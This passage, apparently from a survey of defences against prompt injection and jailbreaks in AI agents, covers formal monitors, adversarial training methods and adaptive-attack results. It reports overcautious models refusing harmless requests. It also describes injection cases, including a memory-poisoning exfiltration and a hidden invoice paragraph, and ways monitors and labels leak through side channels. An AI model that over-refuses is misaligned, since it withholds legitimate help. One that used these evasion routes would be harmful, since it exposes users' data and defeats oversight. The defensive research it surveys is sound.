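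for every pair s, s′ that some mail lets the attacker tell apart, some mail also lets the attacker tell them apart in the reference agent.

The calendar assistant passes because the two mails can differ, and a genuine meeting request would reveal the same availability as the injection. But suppose the assistant also holds a password reset code, and the injection makes it include the code in its reply. The assistant then fails, because no meeting request would make the reference agent do that.

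The main positive result is about a fence, which is a monitor that permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. Any plan that runs behind a fence is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of the messages they receive, but not their timing. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the secrets and the monitor's responses do not affect when the model obeys. For the mail assistant, a fence around the send tool would stop the hidden paragraph from making the assistant send the contract, but it would also stop Ben from getting his agenda, because the assistant has to read his message before it can answer. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, since the reference agent loses the tool as well, and even a monitor that blocks everything easily satisfies it.

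Dongol gives verdicts on 25 small example agents. Several of them concern common defences:

| Defence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the send tool before the agent reads untrusted mail | Secure | The monitor refuses every injected send call |
| Withdraw it after the agent has read the mail and then a secret | Leaks | An injected call can send the secret before the tool is gone |
| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | Leaks | A worst-case model obeys anyway, whatever the marking |
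| Allow one send call per run | Depends on the plan | If the agent reads the mail before sending its own message, the injection can use up the call first |
| Separate reading model without labels | Leaks | The reading model can quote private notes in a reply |
| Separate reading model with labels | Secure | The monitor refuses all replies based on private notes, including honest ones |
| The same, but the plan sends "1" or "0" depending on the reading model's answer | Leaks | Both messages are public, but the choice between them reveals something about the notes |

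The last example shows a weakness of labels that track data but ignore conditions. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to close this channel, which Dongol leaves for future work.

These verdicts are unusually reliable as mathematics because Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, verified all of them, in a development of about 31,600 lines that AI tools helped to write. But they concern simplified agents, and some of the positive ones cover only the attack in the example. For instance, one agent is allowed to fetch only a newsletter's web address, which makes it secure against the two injections in the study. A third injection could tell it to fetch the newsletter if a secret is 0 and the attacker's page otherwise. The monitor would block a request for the attacker's page, but an attacker who can observe whether the newsletter request went out would still learn whether the secret is 0.

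The definition also allows an injection to leak much more than the assistant normally would. Suppose an assistant tells anyone who emails it a four-digit guess whether that guess is the correct PIN. Each guess normally reveals very little. But for any two PINs there is a guess that distinguishes them, so the assistant still counts as relatively secure if an injection makes it send the whole PIN. Dongol points this out and defines a stricter version that rejects such an agent.

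Relative security covers only leaks. The hidden paragraph in the invoice also includes an instruction to archive the message, which would keep the owner from noticing it. The definition does not cover this, or an injection that makes an agent pay a bill twice, because no private data reaches the attacker. Dongol also excludes systems of several agents, guarantees that hold only with some probability, and tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. Agents in which the model chooses each call as it goes along, the standard arrangement that AgentDojo describes, are also out of scope because they have no fixed plan for the reference agent to follow.

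### Policies that depend on uncertain facts

The monitors described so far rely on definite facts, such as whether an address is on a list. Other policies depend on facts that only a fallible program can supply, such as whether a text is confidential. For such policies, Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute an upper limit on the probability that a proposed call breaks the policy, and the monitor blocks the call if the limit exceeds a threshold.

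In their example, an agent is about to call an outside service with a text based on two earlier messages. A classifier estimates the probability that a message contains protected information at 0.45 for the first and 0.25 for the second. A monitor that applied a threshold of 0.5 to each message separately would clear both and allow the call. But the probability that at least one message contains protected information could be as high as 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. If the two were independent, it would be 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.59. A monitor that applies the 0.5 threshold to the call as a whole blocks it whether it uses the upper bound or assumes independence.

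Assuming that failures are independent is often more dangerous. Suppose confidential text leaks only if a detector misses it and a redaction tool then fails to remove it, and each failure has a probability of 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability of a leak is 0.01. If both tools fail on the same unusual documents, it is 0.1. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore take the worst case over all correlations that the developer's information doesn't rule out.

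The exact calculation needs one variable for every combination of true and false facts, or more than a billion variables for 30 facts. The researchers solve a simpler problem that tracks only single facts and pairs of facts. Its answer is never lower than the true worst case, so the method remains sound, but the monitor sometimes blocks a call that was safe enough. In their tests on agents that operate a computer's command line, the method balanced security and usefulness better than earlier ones.

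The result is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. A developer can estimate a tool's failure rate from labelled examples. If a redaction tool fails twice in 1,000 trials, for example, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence is about 0.63%. But Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers cannot influence how often the tools fail, and they leave it to others to check this. The assumption is reasonable for a tool that handles only trusted text, but much less so for a classifier that reads incoming mail, because the attacker writes the mail. In tests by Ma and colleagues, a filter called PIGuard stopped every standard injection against a GPT-4o-mini agent, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded once the attacker adapted to the filter. A limit calculated from the standard attacks would have been far too low for the adapted ones.

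### Proof-carrying pipelines

A developer can also require a proof for each action. In a proof-carrying pipeline, a proposed action comes with a certificate that it meets certain conditions, and a small checker verifies the certificate before the action runs. Nobody has to trust the program that produced the certificate. Koomullil (2026) builds such a system with the proof checker Lean 4 in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*. The language model may only propose actions in a fixed format, with preconditions and postconditions, and they run only if the checker accepts them.

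Some of the certificates depend on judgements that can't be proved, such as whether one sentence paraphrases another. The system lists each of these as a named assumption. This doesn't make the judgements more accurate, but it lets an auditor see what a certificate relies on and reject the certificate if an assumption seems doubtful.

Koomullil tested the action certificates in a simulated file system. They blocked 67% of injected unsafe actions, well below the experiment's target of 95%, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. The certificates blocked no legitimate deletions or similar actions. The proofs were valid, but the conditions the developer had written did not cover the remaining third of the attacks. This was a small test of a company's own design, but it shows that a checker can only enforce the conditions it is given.

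### What the proofs assume

The policy can lack a condition, and the labels can also be wrong. In 2024 Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could make ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory, which the software loaded into every later conversation. The instruction made ChatGPT display images whose web addresses contained the user's messages, which sent those messages to the attacker. Dongol models this attack with a fence that goes up when the agent reads a web page but not when it loads its own memory. The agent leaks the data because its memory contains text from a stranger. It becomes secure if the monitor treats the memory as untrusted too.

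The code that enforces the policy may also have errors. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that *The LLMbda Calculus* criticises CaMeL's interpreter for this. If a plan sets a value only when some untrusted condition holds, the interpreter may still label the value as trusted, even though an attacker influenced it. CaMeL also retries after a refusal, and the pattern of refusals can reveal private information. Peters-Gill and colleagues concede that their own version inherits the labelling problem.

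Finally, every call has to pass through the monitor. None of these theorems protect an agent that also runs a browser outside the monitor's control. Developers can check and repair all these things by ordinary means, and a fault in a few policies or an interpreter is far easier to find than a fault in billions of weights.

### What a correct system still leaves open

Even without such faults, a user can hand decisions over to untrusted text. Ma and colleagues sort requests by how much they leave for the text to decide. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" leaves nothing. "Pay the bill in this file" specifies the action but leaves the amount and recipient to the file. "Do all the tasks on my TODO list" and "Do what Anna's mail asks" leave even the action to the text. On an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, standard attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases for this last kind of request, compared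 with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two.

Restricting the tool calls helped a great deal. Three systems that do this, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of request. But on many of the open-ended requests, Progent and DRIFT allowed the agent only to read, which also prevents it from doing what the user wanted. CaMeL has the same problem with Anna's mail, because its planning model has to write the plan without access to Anna's request. To pay the bill, the agent needs a policy that permits payments to an account named in untrusted text, but such a policy lets whoever writes the file choose the account.

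CaMeL does not guarantee that permitted data is true. If an email gives the wrong time for Thursday's meeting, CaMeL can extract that time and send it to the team without departing from its plan or breaking its policy. The label correctly records that the time came from an email, but not whether the time is right.

Many tasks involve no action. When the owner asks only for a summary of the day's mail, the plan is to read the messages and show the owner the reading model's text. There is no send call to block, so the theorems about tool calls hold trivially and do not keep the false notice about the outside auditor out of the summary. The reading model may present the notice as fact or as an unconfirmed claim, depending on how it responds to misleading text, and its developer can influence that response only through training.

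## How does adversarial training make a model more robust?

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests and follow users' instructions, mostly on ordinary examples. Attackers look for inputs on which that training fails. In adversarial training, developers look for those inputs first, train the model on them, and repeat the search as the weights change.

### The min-max objective

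The standard formulation comes from research on image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the goal as

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an input and y for the correct answer. E is the average over the inputs the network is meant to handle. S is the set of changes the attacker may make to x, and δ is one of those changes. The loss L, usually −ln of the probability the network gives the correct answer, falls as that probability rises. The inner maximisation finds the change that raises the current network's loss the most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these worst losses.

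Suppose the mail assistant's filter describes each message by two numbers, a and b, and calls it hostile if the score 4a + b is positive. One hostile message has a = 0.2 and b = 1.2, which gives a score of 2.0 and a loss of ln(1 + e^(−2)) = 0.13. The attacker may move each number by up to 0.3. The most damaging choice is a = −0.1 and b = 0.9, which lowers the score to 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.47. The developer calculates how the loss at this altered point changes with each weight, then adjusts both weights to reduce it. With a step size of 1, the weight on a falls from 4 to 3.96 and the weight on b rises from 1 to 1.34. The worst-case loss for this message drops to 0.37.

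Ordinary training on the unaltered message would have raised both weights. Adversarial training lowers the weight on a, because the attacker can reverse the sign of a, and makes the model rely more on b, which still indicates a hostile message after the worst change.

The worst change to a deep network's input can't be calculated with a simple formula, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent. The search starts at a random point in S, calculates how the loss changes with each input number, moves every number a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any number that has left S. For CIFAR-10, seven steps per image were enough for training. They also ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. This suggests the search usually gets near the true maximum,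 though there could still be a much worse point that it never reaches.

### Why the search is hard for text

Projected gradient descent relies on small steps, which aren't possible between discrete tokens. The gradient can indicate promising replacement tokens, but the developer has to test them to find out whether they work. GCG, the automated suffix search mentioned earlier, repeats this process many times. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard run that optimises a 20-token suffix for 500 steps. The run uses 513,000 model evaluations across two models, so each model evaluates about 512 candidates per step, or roughly 256,000 in total. This is a negligible share of the 10^100 possible suffixes, but the search still takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than a typical attack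 on an image classifier.

In adversarial training, the developer has to repeat this computation throughout the run, because an attack found for earlier weights may not work on the current ones. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) reports that one GCG attack on a model with 7 billion weights takes about 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor. A short training run of 500 steps with eight new attacks per step would need 4,000 attacks, or about 1,300 processor-hours for the attacks alone.

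### Cheaper substitutes

Training on stored attacks takes less compute than the other options. Jain and colleagues mixed harmful prompts written by human testers into a model's ordinary training data and trained it to refuse them. GCG attacks still succeeded in 95–96% of cases, within about one percentage point of the rate without the extra data. When they also trained the model to make the harmful responses less likely, it began to repeat words such as "cannot" in response to most instructions. The stored prompts contained no optimised suffixes, so the training data didn't include the kind of attack used in the test.

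Mazeika and colleagues made the full search affordable by not starting it afresh each time. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 attacks. At each training step it takes eight of them, improves each with five GCG steps against the current weights, and returns them to the pool. For an attacked prompt x with a harmful target response t and a fixed refusal r, it minimises

−log p(r | x) − log(1 − p(t | x)),

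plus an ordinary training loss on harmless conversations. The first term makes the refusal more probable and the second makes the harmful response less probable. Training took 16 hours on eight A100 processors. GCG then succeeded in 5.9% of attempts, compared with 31.8% for Meta's similarly sized Llama 2. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR's rewrites in ordinary language.

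In continuous adversarial training, the developer perturbs the token embeddings instead of searching through tokens, and can therefore take small steps, as with images. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) use ten steps per prompt and keep each perturbation within 5–10% of the average size of an embedding. One weight update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 for R2D2.

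A ball around the embeddings contains almost no actual texts, which limits the value of proofs about it. For training, however, it only has to contain useful practice examples. On 40 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded in 10% of cases against a model that Xhonneux and colleagues trained this way and in 40% against the R2D2 model. When they repeated the training without perturbations, robustness did not improve, so the gain must have come from the perturbations.

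Nobody has fully explained why training on vectors that correspond to no text helps a model resist attacks made of real text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves, for simplified transformers without softmax, an upper bound on the error under token attacks that falls as the radius of the training perturbations grows. Similarly, *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports theoretical and experimental evidence from Fu and colleagues that training on suffixes of one length can protect against suffixes whose length grows with the square of the training length. These results make it plausible that training on weak attacks can protect against stronger ones, but they do not show how well a particular commercial model will do. Developers can also hedge by training on both text and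 embedding attacks, as *MixAT* (2025) does with rewritten prompts and embedding perturbations.

In latent adversarial training, the developer perturbs the vectors that pass between the network's intermediate layers instead of the embeddings, as *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes. The idea is that these vectors represent meaning more directly, so a small change there may correspond to a large change in wording. Xhonneux and colleagues note that an early version, by Casper and colleagues, did not target any particular harmful output. It made models more likely to forget hidden triggers planted in their training data, but only in some cases.

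All these perturbations stand in for an attacker who writes text. A developer can also train an attacker directly through reinforcement learning, by rewarding a second language model whenever its attack works. This attacker can discover strategies that no template contains. But once the defended model improves, the attacker has to learn again, so the developer must train two models against each other. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as almost infeasible outside the largest AI companies, and notes that companies which do adversarial training against injection at scale keep their methods secret. An attacker rewarded only for success may also keep repeating one trick. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on a few hand-written templates do not generalise beyond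 them, so its method also rewards the attacker for variety.

### Training against injection

In jailbreak training, the correct response to an attack is nearly always a refusal. In training against prompt injection, the model has to carry on with the user's task. It must also treat the same sentence as an instruction in one place and as data in another, so the training has to indicate which text is instructions and which is data.

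StruQ, an earlier method by Chen and other researchers, puts untrusted data in a separate type of message. The mail assistant's software would put the owner's request in one message and the invoice in another, and mark the boundary between them with special tokens. Software outside the model ensures that nothing in the invoice can produce a genuine boundary token, although an attacker can still write a convincing imitation. This separation is weaker than a parameterised query, because the model processes both messages with the same weights and has to learn to treat them differently. StruQ trains the model to do this on injected inputs paired with the responses it should give.

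SecAlign adds the responses it should not give. Chen and colleagues describe how its successor, Meta SecAlign, builds the examples:

1. Take an instruction and its data from an ordinary training set, for instance a request to summarise a report.
2. Insert an instruction from another example at the beginning or end of the data.
3. Have the undefended model answer the original request without the inserted text. This is the desirable response, y₊.
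4. Have the undefended model answer the inserted instruction. This is the undesirable response, y₋.

No human has to write or label anything. The developer then trains the model to prefer y₊ to y₋ using direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let p be the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and p₀ the probability that the undefended model gives to it, both for the injected input. The loss is −ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and

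m = β × [ ln(p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)) − ln(p(y₋)/p₀(y₋)) ].

At the start, p equals p₀, so m = 0 and the loss is 0.69. With the usual β = 0.1, making y₊ ten times as probable and y₋ a tenth as probable raises m to 0.46 and lowers the loss to 0.49. The comparison with p₀ is meant to keep the model from changing so much that it loses its general ability.

Meta SecAlign stops nearly all simple injections, but attackers who adapt to it still succeed most of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to two features of the training, one of which is the reference model. On an injected input, the undefended model may strongly prefer the attacker's instruction, and the loss rewards the new model for staying near that behaviour. Their alternative, SecPO, changes only p₀, which it calculates for the clean input instead of the injected one. If an injection fooled the undefended model, that example then starts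 with a negative m and gets a larger correction. For instance, if the injection shifted the undefended model's preference towards y₋ by 20 on the logarithmic scale, m starts at −2 and the correction is about 1.8 times as large as with DPO (0.88/0.5).

Meta SecAlign also trains only on simple, fixed injections, so its inner maximisation involves almost no search. Chen and colleagues instead search for injections during training. For each example, an attacking model generates eight injections, the model in training responds to each, and a judge model scores how far each response follows the injection. The highest-scoring injection becomes the starting point for the next of 30 rounds, which makes 240 attempts per example and about 4.6 million for the 19,157 examples. Training a Llama model with 8 billion weights took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors.

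They tested the two changes using a different search method, with up to 800 attempts per case. It broke the Meta SecAlign version in 89.1% of cases. Stronger training attacks reduced this to 29.2%, and the new loss to 12.3%. The stored attacks from this run also reduced the search's success rate against a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, from 93.7% to 13.3%. So stored attacks can work well if they are strong to begin with, unlike the human-written prompts that Jain and colleagues used.

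Chen and colleagues also tried perturbing embeddings and did not find it effective against injection, although it works against jailbreaks. This may be because a model can resist many jailbreaks by refusing more often, which doesn't help it tell an instruction in the invoice from one in the owner's request.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, also change the weights but do not involve an inner maximisation. The developer collects examples of harmful content and trains the model so that its internal vectors for that content are at right angles to the original ones. Ideally, the wording of an attacker's request then no longer matters, because the model cannot continue once its vectors start to represent harmful content.

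In adversarial training proper, the developer searches for attacks on the current weights and trains the model's response to them. Circuit breakers replace the attacks with a good collection of harmful content, so training takes much less compute and the result is not tied to one kind of attack. However, the content must be harmful in itself. The mail assistant's contract is the same document whether it goes to the owner's lawyer or to a stranger, so a collection of harmful texts could not include one case without the other.

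### Activation Consistency Training

Activation Consistency Training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced in 2025, also trains the internal vectors but needs no definition of harmful content. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) applies it to reasoning models and to prompt injection. Each training example pairs a clean prompt with a copy that has an injection or jailbreak wording added, and the model learns to have the same internal state for both just before it begins to respond.

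The two prompts end in the same few tokens, typically about six, which close the user's message and open the assistant's. Write h(p, ℓ, t) for the vector that the model in training computes at layer ℓ and position t for prompt p, and h₀ for the same vector in the original model. The loss is

Σ ‖h(p_attacked, ℓ, t) − h₀(p_clean, ℓ, t)‖², summed over all layers ℓ and the shared positions t.

A second term applies the same loss to harmless prompts so that the model keeps its original behaviour on them. For injection, Shah and colleagues used only 500 injected and 500 harmless examples. ACT is particularly convenient for reasoning models, which write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, because it stops before the reasoning starts. Methods that train on responses have to process all of that reasoning.

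The objective resembles noninterference because it trains the model to keep its state unchanged when text is injected. But even a loss of zero would not establish noninterference. The state at the shared positions determines the first token of the response, but every later token can still attend to the injected text, and the loss does not constrain the vectors at those positions. ACT also uses attacks prepared before training, so it is not adversarial training in the strict sense either.

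Shah and colleagues compared ACT with BCT, which uses the same pairs but trains the model to answer the attacked prompt with the original model's full response to the clean one. Both worked well against fixed injections on most models. On Qwen3-8B, for example, ACT reduced the attack success rate on three benchmarks from 45–74% to 0.7–2.7%.

They then trained a new attacker by reinforcement learning against each defended model. For injections, the attacker had to make the response begin with the word "Hacked!". It was trained on about 19,200 attempts and then got eight tries at each of 108 new examples. For jailbreaks, it got up to 40 tries per harmful request. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one try succeeded.

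| Model | Injection: undefended | BCT | ACT | Jailbreak: undefended | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100.0 | 80.6 | 63.0 | 100 | 36 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 | 94.4 | 59.3 | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.9 | 42.6 | 49.5 | 97 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100.0 | 57.4 | 37.0 | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100.0 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 88 | 57 | 33 |

The jailbreak results are impressive, especially because each model's training included only about 100 jailbreak pairs. The injection results are much weaker. An attacker with eight tries still succeeded against Qwen3-8B in most cases, and ACT made almost no difference on Gemma. (A second table in the paper gives injection figures for Gemma and Phi-4 that differ by up to four percentage points.) Real attackers can make more than eight attempts, and Shah and colleagues did not test agents that use tools or attackers who have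 the model's weights.

In another experiment, Shah and colleagues replaced the defended model's reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that concluded it should comply. The ACT versions of all five models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most BCT versions complied. This suggests that ACT works against jailbreaks because it determines the refusal before the reasoning begins, so an attacker gains little by manipulating the reasoning.

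### What a perfect solution would guarantee

The min-max objective provides a guarantee that a list of known attacks does not. Mądry and colleagues point out that if the loss is small for every permitted change, then by definition no permitted attack can fool the network. If the mail assistant's developer let S cover every text an incoming message can contain, found the exact maximum loss for every request, and reduced it to zero everywhere, the assistant would respond correctly to every message, including attacks nobody has thought of.

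The loss can't be exactly zero, because softmax never produces a probability of exactly 1. But if the worst loss for a request is at most ℓ, the model gives the correct response with probability at least e^(−ℓ), whatever the attacker writes. For ℓ = 0.01, that probability is at least 99%, which would still be a strong guarantee.

None of the conditions holds in practice. The search finds only a lower limit on the maximum loss, because a better search may find an input with a higher loss. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 50.0% of images correctly under an attack with seven search steps, the number used in training, but only 45.8% under one with 20 steps. A guarantee requires an upper limit, which verifiers can provide for small networks but not yet for a large language model's responses.

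The attacks used in training also cover only some of the possible attacks. R2D2 searches through suffixes, and embedding perturbations leave the number of tokens unchanged, so neither includes a paragraph hidden in the middle of an invoice. Even on the attacks that training does cover, the loss stays well above zero. The CIFAR-10 network failed on more than half of the attacked images, and the best SecPO models failed in about one case in eight.

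Moreover, training minimises the average worst-case loss, which can be 0.01 even if the loss is 10 on one request in a thousand and zero on the rest. On that one request, the model would give the correct response with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and an attacker who found it could use it every time. The average also covers only requests that resemble the training data. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me how to build a bomb" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". Its training requests were nearly all commands, and it had apparently learned to react to the grammar.

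Finally, the objective takes the correct answer y as given, so someone still has to specify what counts as correct. Meta SecAlign and SecPO define the correct response as the one the model would have given without the inserted text. This definition is right for the hidden paragraph in the invoice, but it would teach the assistant to do nothing about Anna's mail, which the owner asked it to act on. Chen and colleagues exclude such requests from their definition of the problem and call it an open question how to train a model to follow instructions in data only when the user's request allows it.

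The distinction is also hard to draw when an injection looks like part of the job. In one attack that still worked against SecPO, the user asked the agent to repair a programming environment, and the attacker claimed in a project file that the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran an extra program. The agent did both. Some setup files contain genuine requirements of this kind, so training the agent to ignore them all would make it worse at its job.

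### What robustness costs

A model can reduce its adversarial loss by refusing more often, so developers have to counteract this. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" as well as requests about bombs. Common benchmarks missed the problem because they test models without the message markers that chat software adds, and R2D2 refused much less without them. The models trained by Xhonneux and colleagues refused far fewer harmless requests. But when they varied the strength of the training attacks and the penalty for drifting from the original model, the results ranged from robust models that were no longer useful to useful models that were less robust than before training.

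Mądry and colleagues found that a network with too little capacity assigned every image to the same class when trained against strong attacks. A larger network learned to resist attacks, but it classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

Language models can also lose general knowledge. In the injection experiment, ACT lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 83.1% to 74.9%, although the other four models lost only two to four points. BCT did more damage to Phi-4-reasoning, whose accuracy on simple tasks without any attack fell from 69.6% to 6.7%. Phi-4-reasoning was also the only model that resisted the adaptive injection attacks better after BCT than after ACT, so part of its apparent robustness may come from the model no longer working properly.

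The loss is not inevitable. Chen and colleagues' Llama model averaged 46.9% on six benchmarks before training and 47.5% after. Their version of Qwen3.6-27B completed 71.7% of tasks, the same as the original, on a benchmark in which agents have to change their plans according to what they read. In the same test, Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic has hardened against injection, completed 70.0% and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. Chen and colleagues inspected the Opus 5 runs and attribute much of the gap to unnecessary refusals. If the mail assistant refused unnecessarily, Ben might never get his agenda.

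## How well do trained defences hold against attackers who adapt?

Most of the figures supporting these training methods come from the researchers who developed them and depend heavily on which attacks those researchers chose. A static test reuses a fixed set of attacks, often written by others for older models. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the defence and designs attacks against it. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but a model can pass one while resisting few attacks outside the set.

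### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. They used gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and more than 500 human testers from an online competition. For each defence, they picked the attack they thought most likely to work. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because automatic judges can be fooled.

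Three of the 12 defences train the model. Meta SecAlign let through 2% of the static attacks in AgentDojo, but the search attack succeeded against it in 96% of cases. Reinforcement learning succeeded against StruQ in every case the researchers tried. It also had a 100% success rate against circuit breakers on the harmful requests in HarmBench.

The other nine defences add instructions to the prompt, filter inputs or outputs, or run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Most also failed more than 90% of the time. PIGuard, a filter, did better but still let through 71% of attacks. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded in 76% of cases, and one who knew exactly how it works succeeded in 95%.

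Nasr and colleagues warn that these numbers are not necessarily comparable across defences. They largely followed each defence's original evaluation, so the benchmarks and attacks differ. We therefore can't tell from the 100% for circuit breakers and the 96% for Meta SecAlign which is the better defence. On a selected set of scenarios, the search attack succeeded in 69% and the human participants in all of them, but this comparison also needs care because the humans were credited with a scenario if anyone in the competition broke it.

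The results for the trained defences fit an older pattern from image classifiers. Training classifiers on attacks prepared in advance failed against adaptive attackers. Only training that searched for new attacks as the weights changed gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack that the search covered. Meta SecAlign trains on fixed injections, so its failure is little evidence about adversarial training in the strict sense, which requires such a search. SecPO, which does search during training, held up much better in an adaptive test by its developers, though an independent attacker might do better.

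An adaptive test gives only a lower limit on what the best attacker could achieve, and that limit can be loose. Against PIGuard, Ma and colleagues reached 28.0%, while Nasr and colleagues reached 71% in a different set-up. Because tests give only a lower limit, Nasr and colleagues argue that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that a tester can at most try hard to break it and fail.

### Google's tests on Gemini

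*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind applied adversarial training to a commercial model, Gemini 2.5. The company trained the model on thousands of successful injections, paired with responses that carried out the user's request and ignored the injected one.

The first test was static. It used 1,799 prompts, with attacks optimised against the previous model, Gemini 2.0, and tools absent from the training data. The attacks succeeded in 92% of cases on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5.

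They then used three automated methods to optimise new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. In these tests, the user asks for a summary of an email or a calendar invitation, and the injected text is meant to make the model send the user's passport number to the attacker. Two of the methods, TAP and Actor Critic, produce attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search uses random tokens. The table gives the success rate of the best attack each method found.

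| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

On average, training lowered the success rate by about 47 percentage points. It almost eliminated the random-token attacks, even for the calendar, which the training data did not include. But it hardly affected TAP's calendar attack. Each success rate is the share of test conversations in which the same text worked, so an attacker could have sent it to many users without adapting it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness with the static test alone.

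These tests cover the model without the safeguards that Google adds in its products. Shi and colleagues also tried one safeguard, a warning after the untrusted text that tells the model not to reveal private information. TAP's success rate in the calendar test was 94.6% with training alone, 10.8% with the warning alone (on Gemini 2.0) and 6.2% with both, so the warning helped far more than the training in this test. But the warning would also get in the way of legitimate requests. If Anna asked a mail assistant with this warning to send Ben the draft budget, it might refuse. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning works so well partly because the attacks in these tests need only one extra function call.

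The training did not visibly reduce Gemini 2.5 Flash's general ability. The model matched other top models on a public leaderboard when it was released, which Shi and colleagues present as evidence against the view that adversarial training always makes a model worse. However, they used the same three attack methods in training and testing. They say protection against unknown methods cannot be quantified, and consider training necessary but not sufficient.

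Google also found that more capable models are not necessarily more robust. It had run its attacks on successive Gemini models since early 2024, and the models became much better at ordinary tasks without a similar improvement in their resistance to hijacking. Some became easier to hijack, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better.

### OpenAI's browser agent

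OpenAI treats adversarial training as never finished. When the company launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said it had rewarded the model in training for ignoring malicious instructions and had added several layers of safeguards. He still called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem" (Fortune, 2025).

Two months later, OpenAI replaced the agent's model with a newly trained one because its own automated attacker had found a new class of injections. The attacker, a language model that OpenAI trains by reinforcement learning, can test each idea in a simulation and read the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers cannot see. According to OpenAI, it led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps and found strategies that human testers had missed. OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks that still work, releases the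 new version and repeats the process.

This is close to the min-max objective in practice, with a strong search for attacks and repeated updates. But OpenAI published no success rates with its account, so outsiders can't tell how much each round helps.

### Injection rates in 2026

Anthropic publishes much more detailed figures in its system cards, which describe a model's tests. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 covers coding and computer-use agents, tested with an automated attacker from Gray Swan, and browser agents, tested with attacks by professional testers. All figures in the table are for models that write out their reasoning before they act. The success rates in the fourth and fifth columns are for the model without additional safeguards.

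| Agent | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, Opus 4.8 | Successful attempts, Opus 5 | Scenarios broken at least once, Opus 5 | The same, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 7.03% | 0.56% | 13 | 4 |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 7.14% | 0.54% | 1 | 1 |
| Browser | 129 | 10 | 31.5% | 3.70% | 11 | 0 |

The Decoder reported the zero in the last row for the model running in Anthropic's "auto mode", which adds two safeguards. One checks incoming data for text that looks like an injected instruction, and the other blocks dangerous tool calls. Without these safeguards, attackers hijacked the agent in 11 of the 129 scenarios, so the zero is only partly evidence about the model itself.

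The rows also differ in how far the attackers adapted. For coding, Gray Swan tuned its attacker on earlier models and then used it against Opus 5. That resembles Google's static test, in which Gemini 2.5 looked far more robust than it was. For computer use, the attacker could optimise directly on the test cases and still broke only one scenario in 14. Computer-use agents were much easier to hijack a few months earlier. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card appeared in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards.

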